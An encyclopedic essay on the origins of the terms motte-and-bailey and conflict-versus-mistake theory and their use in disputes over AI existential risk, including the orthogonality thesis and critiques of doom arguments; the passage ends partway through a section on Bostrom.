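# Motte-and-bailey and conflict-versus-mistake theory in disputes over AI risk

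## Where the two terms come from

The terms "motte-and-bailey" and "conflict versus mistake theory" both became widely used through Slate Star Codex, the blog where the psychiatrist Scott Alexander wrote about science, politics and reasoning for most of the 2010s. Someone who makes a motte-and-bailey charge accuses a speaker of defending a modest claim while benefiting from a bold one. Conflict theory explains political disagreement as a clash of interests or values, while mistake theory explains it as the result of somebody getting something wrong.

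The two terms originated outside debates about AI, but people who argue about its dangers now use both. Critics of predictions of catastrophe accuse the predictors of motte-and-bailey arguments, and the predictors' defenders accuse the critics of the same. Commentators use conflict-versus-mistake theory to explain why two groups of people who worry about AI get on so badly.

### A castle in a philosophy journal

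The philosopher Nicholas Shackel (2005) introduced the term "motte and bailey" in print in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, an attack on postmodernism. He complained that philosophers had refuted postmodernist doctrines many times, yet readers kept falling for them. Instead of refuting them again, he named five rhetorical manoeuvres, hoping the names would add to "a vocabulary of dismissal". His targets included Michel Foucault, Jean-François Lyotard, Richard Rorty and the sociologists of science. He thought they shared the doctrine that rationality puts no objective constraint on anyone and is whatever people make it.

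A motte-and-bailey castle is a medieval fortification with a stone tower on a mound, the motte, surrounded by a stretch of good land, the bailey, inside a ditch. The tower is dark and damp, and nobody wants to live there, but it exists to protect the land. The ditch is enough to stop a few attackers, but when many come, the defenders give up the land and wait in the tower until the attackers lose patience, then return to the land.

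Shackel used the motte-and-bailey castle as a metaphor for a way of arguing. The bailey is the bold claim that a speaker wants to hold but can defend only weakly. The motte is a modest claim that the speaker cares less about but can easily defend, and retreats to when challenged. A motte-and-bailey doctrine is a body of claims that survives because its holders move between the two.

Shackel's simplest cases depend on a single ambiguous sentence. In 1996 the physicist Alan Sokal fooled a cultural-studies journal into printing a parody that denied there is an external world independent of humanity. The literary theorist Stanley Fish defended the sociologists of science by saying that of course they think the world is real, and that only the vocabularies people use to describe it are socially constructed. Shackel saw this as a retreat to the motte. Hardly anyone disputes that people make their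 own vocabularies, but the phrase "the social construction of reality" would have excited few people if it had meant only that.

Shackel's longest example is Foucault on truth. Foucault wrote of a "politics of truth" and held that truth is already power. He also wrote that "truth" is to be understood as a system of ordered procedures for producing and circulating statements. Shackel replaced the word "truth" in the passage with this definition and found that it became a set of ordinary remarks about social institutions. He then read Foucault as offering a real theory of truth, on which a belief is true if a society has manufactured it in the right way. On that theory, the sun went round the earth in Ptolemy's day, because Ptolemy's society had manufactured that belief. Shackel concluded that the passage is either dull or false, and that it seems glamorous because it leaves open which reading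 is meant.

He called the diagnosis "invariably fatal" to a doctrine. That is a strong claim, given that he said he had no room in the paper to defend the thesis that postmodernism as a whole fits the pattern. He gave examples and trusted readers who knew the field to recognize the pattern elsewhere in it.

Shackel presented the idea of the motte-and-bailey in May 2003, in a conference paper, *Two Rhetorical Manoeuvres*, at the University of Windsor in Canada. Harris replied to that paper in *Commentary on Shackel* (2003). The term is usually dated to 2005, when Shackel's journal article appeared.

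### From the journal to general use

The term "motte-and-bailey" reached a large public in 2014, partly by accident. Alexander had been writing about a tactic he saw in online social-justice movements, and a reader told him that a philosopher had already named it. He adopted the name in an essay, where he admitted that he did not know enough about postmodernism to say whether the philosopher's original critique was fair. Malcolm Pollack quoted the essay at length on his blog on 5 August, in *Motte And Bailey* (2014), and called it "apparently oft-cited".

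Within weeks, Shackel, who invented the concept, wrote on Oxford's Uehiro blog in September 2014 about a "flurry of use" of it in ethics, politics and religion. He was impressed by how well the new users handled it. His one correction was that a motte-and-bailey doctrine is a body of claims and so cannot strictly be a fallacy.

Alexander returned to the subject that November in Slate Star Codex's *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte*, the version that most later writers follow. Here the motte-and-bailey becomes a move in conversation. A person makes a bold claim and, when someone objects, claims to have meant something obvious all along. Once the objector has gone, the person repeats the bold claim. The post drops the earlier caveat about postmodernism. Its examples include believers who say that God parts seas but tell atheists that God is another name for the beauty and order of the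 universe, and sellers of quack medicine who promise cures but speak only of comfort and hope when pressed.

Two of the examples come from Alexander's own circles. One concerns the rationalist community, whose members, many of them readers of his blog, try to reason better and took an early interest in the risks of AI. Critics said the community defined rationality as whatever helps you reach your goals, which nobody can oppose, and then treated agreement as a commitment to Bayesian statistics. The other concerns the "singularity". Some enthusiasts said one was certain because the word just means a time when technology becomes too strange to imagine. The rest of the time, Alexander wrote, they used it to mean an "intelligence explosion", in which machines improve themselves at a runaway pace, a prediction that needs far more evidence. The standard exposition of motte-and-bailey, from 2014,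 thus included a criticism of forecasts of advanced AI, and Alexander was friendly to the people he criticized.

Others soon added to the list of examples. In December the economics blog Econlib (2014) quoted the post and proposed cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them. By the summer of 2020 RealClearInvestigations (2020) had described the manoeuvre as a weapon of choice for both sides in American politics. It said both used near-harmless slogans as cover, one for plans to abolish the police and the other for Donald Trump's border wall. Shackel told the outlet that the manoeuvre was "a very powerful device of sophistry". Heterodox Academy, an association of academics that campaigns for open debate in universities, has also retold the castle story and finds the pattern in debates on almost every important social issue.

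The word "motte" also became the name of an online forum. Readers of Slate Star Codex had a forum on Reddit, whose moderators confined the angriest political subjects to a single thread that drew thousands of comments a week. In *RIP Culture War Thread* (February 2019), Alexander explained that he had asked the moderators to close the thread after people harassed him over it, and that one of the harassers had phoned the clinic where he worked to try to get him fired. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *De-sneering my life* that the thread had moved to a new Reddit forum called "TheMotte". Its organisers asked members always to keep to claims they could defend, even when nobody was challenging them, and kept the rule when The Motte set up its own website. They were asking people to stay in the part of the castle that Shackel had described as a damp tower where nobody would choose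 to live.

### Conflict and mistake

Alexander published *Conflict Vs. Mistake* on his blog, Slate Star Codex, in January 2018. He started from an article in the online magazine *Jacobite* that accused socialists of never discussing the practical difficulties of government, such as how to stop officials from serving themselves. When he tried to think how a Marxist would answer, he remembered a distinction drawn by the commenter no_bear_so_low.

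Mistake theory now means the view that political disagreement comes mainly from errors about facts or means, so that evidence and debate can settle it. Alexander compares this to doctors arguing over the diagnosis of a sick patient, the state. Conflict theory is the view that disagreement comes mainly from opposed interests or values, so that power settles it. He compares this to a war in which blocs fight over whether the state will enrich an elite or help the people. LessWrong's reference page *Conflict vs Mistake* describes Jeremy Bentham, who wanted a formula for calculating which social measures do good, as leaning towards mistake theory, and Karl Marx, who blamed society's ills on class conflict, as a conflict theorist.

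In the post, Alexander wrote that he had long treated conflict theorists as people making an elementary error, and that he had been wrong to do so. He still thought mistake theory was generally the more useful view, but he was less sure than before. The post drew more than a thousand comments. By 29 January he had answered some of them in Slate Star Codex's *Highlights From The Comments On Conflict Vs. Mistake* (2018). There he called his descriptions of both sides deliberate caricatures and said that everyone combines the two views in some proportion.

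Accounts of the origin differ a little. LessWrong's page traces the idea to a Reddit post by no_bear_so_low, while EA Forum's *Conflict theory vs. mistake theory* says Alexander credited an earlier blog post. Either way, nearly everyone who uses the distinction got it from Alexander.

Alexander's "conflict theory" is easily confused with the much older sociological theory of the same name. Alexander himself noted a relation to the "three perspectives of sociology", a textbook scheme that sets conflict theory beside structural functionalism and symbolic interactionism, but the two senses are only loosely linked. A sociologist who works with conflict theory explains how a society holds together or changes by looking at how its groups struggle over resources and power. A structural functionalist asks what schools, churches or families contribute to keeping the society stable. Neither theory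 commits the sociologist to a view about why a particular opponent disagrees or whether it is worth arguing with him, which is what Alexander's pair is about. One of the readers he quoted in the follow-up, on Slate Star Codex, called himself a Marxist and said that he mostly looked at the world through mistake theory, which would be puzzling if the two senses were the same. In arguments about AI, "conflict theory" nearly always has Alexander's sense.

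### The parties to the AI disputes

Both terms spread from circles close to one side of the AI risk dispute. LessWrong and the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, are also meeting places for people who fear that AI could end in catastrophe. A critic of the 2018 post immediately raised this connection. The critic cited $1,627,000 that the investor Peter Thiel had given to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, and described Alexander as an affiliate. Alexander replied on Slate Star Codex that he had done a few weeks of writing for the institute five years before and had since only donated money. The connection does not make the terms wrong, but it helps to explain why some people they are applied to distrust them.

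"AI safety" here means the research and advocacy community concerned mainly with the risk that people lose control of advanced AI or that it causes a catastrophe. Its members study how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, test new models for dangerous abilities, and press governments for rules. Many work at the companies that build the most capable systems, while others work at universities and non-profits.

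Much of their concern is with existential risk, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in the early 2000s. It means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Permanent control of humanity by machines, or by a tyranny that nobody could ever remove, would therefore count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

"AI ethics" is the research and advocacy community concerned mainly with bias, labour, surveillance and concentrated power in AI now in use. Its members have measured how much more often face-recognition software fails on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men, and have documented the working conditions of people who label data for AI companies. They come from computer science, law, the social sciences and civil-rights groups. Their dispute with AI safety began before the open letters of 2023 brought it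 into the newspapers.

The other two parties are defined by what they assert. A doom claim is the claim that advanced AI will probably cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and started LessWrong, is its best-known advocate. A dismissal is the claim that existential risk from AI is unreal, negligible or not worth policy attention. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, is a prominent dismisser.

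Many positions fall between these two. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at five per cent and wants a treaty to reduce it believes in an existential risk but is not making a doom claim. Someone who thinks the danger is remote but wants a government institute to monitor it is not dismissing it either.

The four groups also overlap. Many AI safety researchers think that things will probably go well. Some people in AI ethics take extinction seriously, while others dismiss it, as do investors and engineers with whom they agree about little else. Few people call themselves "doomers". The word is used mostly by opponents, and loosely, since it can cover both someone who puts the risk at five per cent and someone who puts it at ninety-five.

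A motte-and-bailey charge is meant to point out a fault in how someone defends a claim, whether or not the claim is true. An advocate who switches between "AI might be dangerous" and "AI will almost certainly kill everyone" is open to the charge even if the second claim turns out to be correct. Conflict theory and mistake theory are meant to explain why people disagree. Even when two people each consistently defend one clear claim, it can be unclear whether they differ over the evidence or over whose interests should come first.

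## How a motte-and-bailey charge works and when it fails

In a motte-and-bailey move, someone makes a bold claim, retreats to a modest one when challenged, and later returns to the bold one. Critics often leave out the last step, although the charge depends on it. One of the examples on Slate Star Codex includes it. A believer warns that anyone who rejects Jesus will burn in hell for ever. A listener objects that this is cruel, and the believer explains that "hell" is just a word for being without God, which God allows people to choose. The listener replies that this does not sound so bad and that he will go on rejecting Jesus, and the believer goes back to describing hell as a place of fire and worms. If the believer had kept to the mild definition, the listener would have won the argument about eternal torture, but the return to the bold claim takes back that concession.

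A speaker who has retreated to the modest claim can also make the critic look unfair by complaining that the critic attributed something absurd to him. Shackel made this point to a reader on Practical Ethics, the Oxford blog that published his 2014 post on the term.

The four steps need not happen in one conversation. Another reader of the post described people who tell the public conspiracy theories about vaccines or climate science, but tell experts only that the evidence is uncertain. Because they make the bold and modest claims to different audiences, they may never have to take anything back.

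### A doctrine and the fallacies it permits

Shackel used "fallacy" on Practical Ethics to mean an invalid argument. He objects to the phrase "motte-and-bailey fallacy" because the propositions in a doctrine are not an argument until somebody uses some of them to support others.

He also rejected the description "strategic equivocation". People equivocate when they use the same words in two senses, and a speaker can retreat without doing that. Someone who says that AI will probably kill everyone, and under pressure says that AI could do serious damage, has replaced one claim with another without changing the meaning of any word. A critic who looks only for ambiguous words will miss the switch.

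Shackel said he was partly to blame for the confusion, because his original paper had introduced motte-and-bailey doctrines together with what he called Troll's Truisms. These are ambiguous sentences with an exciting false reading and a trivial true one, such as "reality is socially constructed". The philosopher Daniel Dennett called such sentences "deepities".

A motte-and-bailey doctrine can consist entirely of Troll's Truisms, but Shackel also allowed for a looser form, in which a theory has a core of defensible, unoriginal claims surrounded by exciting, weakly defended ones. Each claim in such a theory may be perfectly clear, and the problem is how its supporters move between them.

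People can easily build fallacies on a motte-and-bailey doctrine. The basic one, according to Shackel's post on Practical Ethics, is to offer arguments for the modest claims as if they were arguments for the bold ones. Its crudest form is "Motte, therefore Bailey". Someone would commit it by arguing for Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, and concluding without further premises that advanced AI will have murderous goals. If the speaker supplies and defends the missing premises, the argument avoids this fallacy, because the modest claim is then only its first step.

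### When different people hold the two claims

The distinction between a doctrine and a fallacy matters most when a critic accuses a group. By 2014, Shackel had read some discussions in which people defended a group by saying that its bold and modest claims came from different members. On Practical Ethics, he accepted that this would be a good defence against an accusation of fallacy, because the critic must point to a single argument, and remarks by different people do not make one. He thought the defence failed against an accusation about a doctrine, because people who declare that they hold the same doctrine share responsibility for it, and some of them can advance the bailey "under the cover provided by others who defend the Motte".

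Shackel's answer works only if people share a doctrine and have declared that they hold it. Members of a church with a written creed meet that condition, but two people who both worry about AI may not. If one puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% and the other at 95%, they hold rival estimates, and each may think the other badly wrong. A critic who quotes them side by side, as if one person had said both things, creates the inconsistency himself.

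The charge would be stronger with evidence that the modest claim served as cover for the bold one. Suppose an organisation collects signatures for a statement that AI carries some risk of catastrophe, then cites the signatories in support of a ban that only a high risk would justify. The organisation has used the modest claim to win support for the bold one, even if none of the signatories ever changed position.

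*Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014), a conference paper on the theory of argument, describes another kind of cover, the "iron man", which is a version of somebody's argument that another person has made stronger than the original. In a television interview, Lesley Stahl correctly said that Ronald Reagan had raised taxes, and the Republican congressman Eric Cantor denied that he ever had. A blogger then defended Cantor by pointing out that Reagan had cut taxes overall, with the top rate falling from 70% to 28%. This was a much better claim, but Cantor had not made it, and it made Stahl look wrong about the facts. The retreat from the false claim to the defensible one thus took two people, Cantor and the blogger.

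Improving other people's arguments is usually a good habit, because anyone who wants the truth should prefer to face the best version of an opposing view. *Don't Feed The Trolls* counts it as a fault in a few circumstances, including when the improved version makes earlier critics seem to have attacked a position nobody held. Critics of a group can use this as a narrower test than Shackel's. A moderate who says "I believe something weaker than he does" shields nobody from criticism, but one who says "what he really means is this" may well do so if the other person meant what he said.

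### The weak man

A critic can cheat in the opposite direction by attacking a weak man, which is a real but unrepresentative and poor version of an opposing view, as if it were the whole view. This differs from the more familiar straw man, which is a version nobody holds. An example on Slate Star Codex is the argument that religion is barbaric because some religious people want to kill all gay people. A few do want that, and it is fair to criticize them, but the criticism doesn't apply to other believers, such as the Pope.

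Alexander called the weak man a mirror image of the motte-and-bailey, an idea he thought came from his friend Robby Bensinger. Defenders use a motte-and-bailey to replace a weak position with a strong one, while attackers use a weak man to replace a strong position with a weak one.

Philosophers had described the weak man years before. *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* (2008) discusses Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin's 2006 proposal to recognise a "selection form" of the straw man. In this form, a critic quotes an opponent accurately but picks a weak one, and so misrepresents how strong the opposition is as a whole.

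The same thing can happen with one person's arguments. *Don't Feed The Trolls* gives the example of a supporter of local food who offers several independent reasons for it, including lower fuel use. A critic shows that the fuel savings are tiny and declares the whole movement ludicrous. The critic may be right about fuel but hasn't addressed the other reasons.

Attacking a weak version of a position is sometimes fair, because bad arguments can have many believers and somebody has to deal with them. *Don't Feed The Trolls* gives the example of someone who mocks a blogger's argument that gay marriage would lead to men marrying their box turtles, without pretending that this is the best argument on that side. According to the paper, such an attack becomes a fallacy when the critic uses the easy victory to end the discussion too early and to suggest that everyone on the other side is incompetent.

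Two people who know both terms can therefore reach a stalemate where one complains of a weak man and the other of a motte-and-bailey. In Alexander's example on Slate Star Codex, the defender says feminism means that women are people, and the attacker says it means that all men are terrible. Each can accuse the other of choosing a convenient version, and no fact about "real" feminism will settle the dispute.

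Alexander advised people to drop the disputed word and argue about a specific proposition instead of looking for the real version. A seller who starts talking about the comfort a remedy brings has obviously changed the subject if the question is whether it cures cancer, but not if the question is whether quack medicine is "okay". Alexander added that if it is even slightly hard to work out who is committing which offence, the discussion went wrong several steps earlier.

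The advice to agree on a specific proposition is useful to two people who want to settle a disagreement. They can replace "Is AI dangerous?" with a question about what will happen, by when, and how likely it is. The advice is less useful to a critic who wants to judge a movement by its speeches, books and fundraising letters, because nobody has agreed on a proposition and the writers are free to be vague. The critic has to work out which claim the audience will have taken away, and that depends partly on evidence about the audience.

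### Retreats that are honest

Almost every serious position has the shape Shackel described, so he cannot be right, without qualification, that diagnosing a motte-and-bailey doctrine is always fatal to it. Historians, physicists and political parties all have a core of claims they can defend against nearly anyone, surrounded by claims they suspect, estimate or find it useful to assume. People develop ideas by working outwards from what they are sure of. They may honestly not know where the secure claims end, since a claim just beyond them can look equally obvious.

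How well someone defends a claim also depends on their knowledge. A specialist may have good answers to objections that an amateur can't meet, so an amateur's retreat to the modest claim is weak evidence against the bold one. Shackel often wrote as if the bold claim were false and the modest one trivially true, but in a live dispute people are usually arguing about whether the bold claim is true.

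The fault in a motte-and-bailey lies mainly in how someone uses two claims, one bold and one modest. Someone who gives up the bold claim under criticism and stays with the modest one has made a concession, and someone who later returns to the bold claim with new arguments has done nothing wrong either. The charge fits someone who keeps asserting the bold claim when nobody objects and retreats to the modest one whenever somebody does, without ever defending the bold one.

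In his doctoral dissertation, *Here be Dragons*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry (2011) compared the motte-and-bailey with other ways of protecting a belief from evidence. He distinguished immunizing strategies, which believers bring in from outside to rescue a theory in trouble, from defence mechanisms, which are part of the theory itself. He found both in pseudoscience, and he treated the motte-and-bailey as one of a family of tricks that turn a theory into a moving target.

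One of Boudry's examples fits all four steps. The biochemist Michael Behe, an advocate of intelligent design, calls a biological system "irreducibly complex" if it stops working when any part is removed. He argues that such a system could not have evolved, because an earlier version with a part missing would have been useless. Critics reply that evolution often takes indirect routes and adapts parts that used to do something else. According to Boudry, Behe then retreats to the true but not very interesting claim that some systems stop working when they lose a part, and afterwards goes on using the concept as though it were a serious problem for evolution. Boudry found the ambiguity in the definition itself, so in a case like this Shackel seems right to blame the doctrine as well as the people who argue for it.

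Boudry's other cases show that a retreat can be dishonest even if nobody later returns to the original claim. Jehovah's Witnesses had predicted that Christ would return in 1873–74. When nothing happened, they reinterpreted the prediction so that it had come true, saying that he had returned as an invisible spirit. Someone making an honest retreat would have admitted that the claim had changed. This reinterpretation is a different offence from the motte-and-bailey, and a critic who confuses the two will demand evidence of a return to the original claim that never took place.

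Boudry also reported that the philosopher André Kukla had named both halves of the manoeuvre in 2000. In Kukla's "switcheroo", a writer argues for a weak version of a hypothesis and then pretends to have established a strong one. In the "reverse switcheroo", the writer asserts the strong version and, when challenged, pretends to have meant the weak one. Anyone who alternates between the two can maintain an indefensible position for ever.

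None of this gives a sharp boundary between refining a view and dodging criticism. Scientists routinely add assumptions to a theory to deal with awkward results, and many of these additions turn out to be right. Boudry conceded that such changes can look respectable at first, and that there is often no clear point at which they start serving only to protect the theory. An observer may have to watch a dispute for some time to tell which a speaker is doing.

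### Whether the label helps

Boudry later became sceptical of fallacy labels in general. In *The Fake, the Flimsy, and the Fallacious*, Boudry, Paglieri and Pigliucci (2015) argued that lists of fallacies are of little use against real arguments, because of a dilemma they called the Fallacy Fork. If a critic defines a fallacy strictly, as an argument whose conclusion is supposed to follow necessarily from its premises but does not, it is clearly an error, but hardly anyone commits it. If the critic loosens the definition to fit how people really argue, examples are very common, but many of them are reasonable.

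One of their cases is a person who eats a mushroom, feels sick a few hours later and blames the mushroom. The inference is sensible because some mushrooms are poisonous and poison causes nausea, even though textbooks warn against inferring that one event caused another just because it came first. It is weaker if the person is prone to airsickness and is on an aeroplane that has just taken off. The argument has the same form both times, so nobody could tell the good inference from the bad one by form alone.

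A motte-and-bailey charge faces the same dilemma. On a strict definition, a speaker makes a bold claim, knowingly pretends to have meant a distinct, more modest one, and later returns to the bold claim without new support. That is clearly dishonest, but critics can seldom prove what a speaker knew or intended. On a loose definition, a person or movement is guilty if it has a bolder and a more modest version of its view, but nearly everyone does, and there is nothing wrong with it.

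Speakers can also make the strict version harder to prove by leaving the bold claim unsaid. Boudry and colleagues imagine a debater who mentions that a drug company pays his opponent. If anyone accuses him of implying that the opponent's arguments are therefore worthless, he can deny that he was making an argument at all. An advocate can likewise let an audience infer a bold claim from a frightening or soothing story and later deny having made it.

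Boudry and colleagues thought that people mostly use fallacy labels to avoid an argument. They pointed out that climate-change deniers accuse scientists of mistaking sequence for cause when the scientists attribute global warming to carbon emissions. They considered everyday accusations of fallacy close to name-calling, and proposed that someone who suspects a fallacy should ask for clarification instead. If a speaker brings up an opponent's character, for instance, the critic can ask how it bears on the question. The speaker may give a good reason, deny having meant anything by it, or reveal that the remark was only hostile.

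A critic who suspects a motte-and-bailey can ask whether the speaker holds the modest claim or the bold one, and whether the speaker's conclusion follows from that claim. An honest speaker loses nothing by answering, and the critic can point to the answer if the speaker later returns to the bold claim.

Not everyone accepted the case against labels. The sceptic Steven Novella, writing on The NESS (2017), agreed that the Fallacy Fork exists but thought fallacies were still useful to people who argue with believers in pseudoscience. He reported that Pigliucci, who co-wrote the paper, also disagreed with Boudry. In his answer to critics, Boudry recalled that Novella had told him to "get out more" and that other readers had claimed there was abundant evidence of fallacies in real life. Boudry has kept his view and repeated the argument for general readers in Persuasion's *The Fallacy Fallacy*.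 The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) quoted a passage in which he said he had tried the common classroom exercise of hunting for fallacies and mostly found none.

Both men relied on experience, and they may have been looking at different kinds of argument. Whichever of them is right about how common fallacies are, a critic can use the motte-and-bailey label as a guide to what to look for, but still has to show that the speaker's conclusion depends on a claim the speaker will not defend.

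### A worked example

Arithmetic can sometimes show whether a conclusion depends on the bold claim. All the numbers in this example are invented.

A speaker says there is a 60% chance of a catastrophe from advanced AI and calls for a costly policy to reduce it. A critic questions the figure. The speaker replies that a 5% chance would justify the same policy.

Suppose the policy would remove a fifth of the risk, however large the risk is. If the risk is 60%, the policy would lower the chance of catastrophe by 12 percentage points, and if it is 5%, by one point. Let L be the loss from a catastrophe and C the cost of the policy, in the same units. The policy is worth its cost if the reduction in probability, multiplied by L, is greater than C.

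- At 60%, it pays if 0.12 × L is greater than C, so L divided by C must exceed 8.3.
- At 5%, it pays if 0.01 × L is greater than C, so L divided by C must exceed 100.

The table gives the average benefit per unit of cost at three ratios of loss to cost. A figure above 1 means the policy is worth having.

| Loss divided by cost | Benefit per unit of cost at 60% | Benefit per unit of cost at 5% | Result |
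|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.05 | The policy fails on either claim |
| 30 | 3.6 | 0.3 | The policy pays only on the bold claim |
| 200 | 24 | 2 | The policy pays on either claim |

If the ratio is above 100, the speaker's reply is sound and his retreat is harmless. He may still believe in the 60%, but he has shown that the policy does not depend on it, so the critic should stop arguing about the figure.

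If the ratio is between 8.3 and 100, his reply is false, because a 5% chance would not justify the policy. To justify it, he needs the claim he has just stopped defending. If he keeps campaigning for the policy as though he had answered the critic, he is arguing "Motte, therefore Bailey".

Even then he does not need the full 60%, because at a ratio of 30 the policy breaks even when the chance of catastrophe is one in six, or about 17%. A fair critic would ask him to defend 17%, since refuting the 60% estimate would not be enough to defeat the policy and defending 5% would not be enough to save it.

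Whether 5% is enough can depend on the policy. A rule that companies must report dangerous incidents might impose very little burden, while a worldwide halt to AI development would impose a large one. The speaker could be right that 5% is enough for the reporting rule but wrong that it is enough for the halt, even if each reduced the risk by a fifth. To support the charge, a critic has to say which policy it concerns.

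The calculation also assumes that the two sides agree on the size of the loss and that the policy creates no dangers of its own. Someone who counts everyone who might ever be born can make L so large that the ratio exceeds 100 for almost any policy. A critic who rejects that way of counting disagrees with the speaker about the value of future lives, and accusing the speaker of switching between probabilities does not address that disagreement.

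### Five questions for a charge

A motte-and-bailey charge is sound if the critic can answer yes to all of these questions.

1. Do both claims come from the same speaker, or from people who have declared that they hold the same doctrine? If they come from people whom only the critic has grouped together, the charge fails, and the critic may be attacking a weak man.
2. Are there two distinct claims, one clearly bolder than the other? A speaker who explains the same claim in plainer words has not moved.
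3. Did the speaker retreat to the modest claim because of a challenge? People often state a view more cautiously in one place than in another for reasons of space or subject.
4. Did the speaker, or another holder of the doctrine, afterwards return to the bold claim without new arguments for it? If nobody did, the retreat may have been an honest concession.
5. Does the conclusion that the speaker wants people to accept need the bold claim, or at least something stronger than the modest one? If the modest claim is enough, as it is in the example when the loss is more than 100 times the cost, the speaker has been careless at worst and the conclusion stands.

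## Charges against claims of AI doom

Most later charges against claims of AI doom have the same structure as Scott Alexander's 2014 example on Slate Star Codex, in which "singularity" could refer to either of two different claims, one about unimaginably strange technology and the other about an intelligence explosion.

New medicines or sources of energy could make the world unrecognisable without any machine improving itself. The statistician I. J. Good made a separate argument for an intelligence explosion in 1965, which Müller and Cannon (2021) quote in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. Good reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that far surpassed every human at intellectual work could design even better ones.

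Alexander did not name or quote anyone, however, so readers cannot check whether the same people made both claims or returned to the bold one after a challenge. Whether they needed the bold claim depends on what they were arguing for. Someone who says that nobody can plan for the year 2100 needs only the claim about strange technology, while someone who asks for money to control self-improving machines needs to show at least a fair chance of an intelligence explosion.

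An intelligence explosion might turn out well, as the futurist Ray Kurzweil expects, so a prediction of doom also needs a claim about what a superintelligent machine would want. Critics have aimed most of their motte-and-bailey charges at that claim.

### The orthogonality thesis

Nick Bostrom proposed the orthogonality thesis in 2012, partly to counter the common assumption that a machine much cleverer than humans would also be wiser and kinder. He wrote that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", and that more or less any pairing of the two "could in principle" exist. By "intelligence" he meant roughly the ability to work out how to reach a goal, and a final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. On this view, a superintelligent machine could have making paperclips as its only final goal.

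In *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on the AI safety reference site Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguished a weak and a strong form of the thesis. In the weak form, if a mind could work out how to pursue a goal, then some possible agent pursues it. In the strong form, that agent need not be unusually complicated, inefficient or confused.

He argued for the strong form by imagining aliens who pay a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of paperclips. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same practical questions, so its pointless goal need not make it less capable. The thesis excludes goals that nobody could work out how to achieve, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

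The strong form of the orthogonality thesis concerns how hard it would be for a mind to pursue a goal. It is easy to mistake for a forecast, but Yudkowsky wrote on Arbital that it implies nothing about which minds researchers will want to build. He concluded from it that people can build a nice AI, and that if they try and fail, the AI will not correct their mistake by deciding to be nice.

### Cooper's motte and two baileys

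Sasha Cooper thought that many effective altruists were getting much more out of the thesis than this. In *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* (2022), Cooper accused people who argue for work on AI of sliding between three claims:

- **Motte:** almost any motivation could in theory accompany high intelligence, so AI will not necessarily be friendly.
- **Inner bailey:** there is a substantial chance that AI will be unfriendly, so people should be cautious.
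- **Outer bailey:** intelligence and motivation are almost unrelated, so a friendly AI is extremely unlikely.

The outer bailey depends on something like a random choice of goals. If an agent's goals can't be inferred from its intelligence, and only a tiny share of possible goals is compatible with human survival, then a randomly chosen goal for a superintelligence would almost certainly be incompatible with it. But the motte gives no reason to think that anyone will choose goals at random. Software engineers overwhelmingly want to avoid wiping out the world, and Cooper thought this was perhaps the most important of nine possible reasons why intelligent machines might have friendly motives.

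Some of the confusion comes from the language. On a statistics website, the most popular answers explain "orthogonal" as "not correlated", which suggests the outer bailey. Stuart Armstrong, who wrote the other main paper on the thesis, said that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's possible final goals. Cooper thought the natural reading was that every goal is about equally likely. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, replied that nobody who knows what "constraint" means would read it that way. Cooper did not think that Bostrom or Armstrong had meant to mislead anyone.

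Cooper tried to measure the confusion with two small online polls. In one, 14 of 16 people chose the answer that, according to the orthogonality thesis, intelligence and goals have no relationship or only an extremely weak one. Someone then pointed out that respondents might have taken "no relationship" to mean that neither logically implies the other, which is the motte. In a reworded poll, 10 of 13 people chose answers about theoretical possibility, but an early commenter had called the statistical reading clearly false, which probably discouraged others from choosing it. Cooper guessed that between 20% and 80% of the effective altruists who knew the thesis misread it, a range too wide to show much about how common the misreading is.

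Cooper also found the stronger reading in print. A paper comparing spending on AI safety with spending on emergency food supplies described an AI's goals as "essentially arbitrary" and cited Bostrom. The philosopher William MacAskill wrote in *What We Owe the Future* that the aims of a runaway AI would "almost certainly" differ from humanity's. But he was describing one scenario, and an AI's aims could differ from ours without being lethal.

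Byrnes answered that orthogonality is only "one little ingredient" of the case for AI safety, and that he had never seen anyone treat it as the whole case. Well-known writers add other premises, such as instrumental convergence and the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once someone optimises for it. But another reader commented that, before reading the post, they had thought orthogonality was the main reason researchers were worried. Cooper was concerned about readers like this, who decide where to donate or what career to follow without knowing the technical literature.

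A critic can easily create the fault by cutting a quotation short, as happened in the same discussion. One commenter quoted a summary of the problem that Yudkowsky wrote for the economist Bryan Caplan, in which he lists orthogonality, instrumental convergence and rapid gains in ability, and concludes that unfriendly AI is a critical problem. The commenter objected that this shows only that AI might be unfriendly, not how hard it would be to make it friendly. Another reader checked the original and found that Yudkowsky had immediately added that there were further reasons why the problem might be difficult.

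Cooper's charge passes part of the five-part test from the previous section. The claims are distinct, and anyone who wants to fund AI safety ahead of other causes needs at least the inner bailey. But the charge fails the part of the test that requires a retreat. When Cooper expressed doubts about the level of risk, people replied with Bostrom's image of the two axes. They were still defending the bold claim and offering the modest one as a reason for it, which is the fallacy "Motte, therefore Bailey". People who sincerely believe that the orthogonality thesis rules out any correlation are mistaken rather than evasive. Cooper's advice to argue for the inner bailey on its own evidence, and to mention orthogonality sparingly, is good whether or not anyone has been evasive.

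### Whether Bostrom made the same leap

In 2024 the AI researcher Nora Belrose brought the charge against Bostrom himself. She argued that, on the most straightforward reading of chapters 7 and 8 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he moves from what is possible to what is probable, since he would otherwise have had little reason to make such a weak claim about what is possible. A defender replied that Bostrom had given a separate argument about which goals are easier to build.

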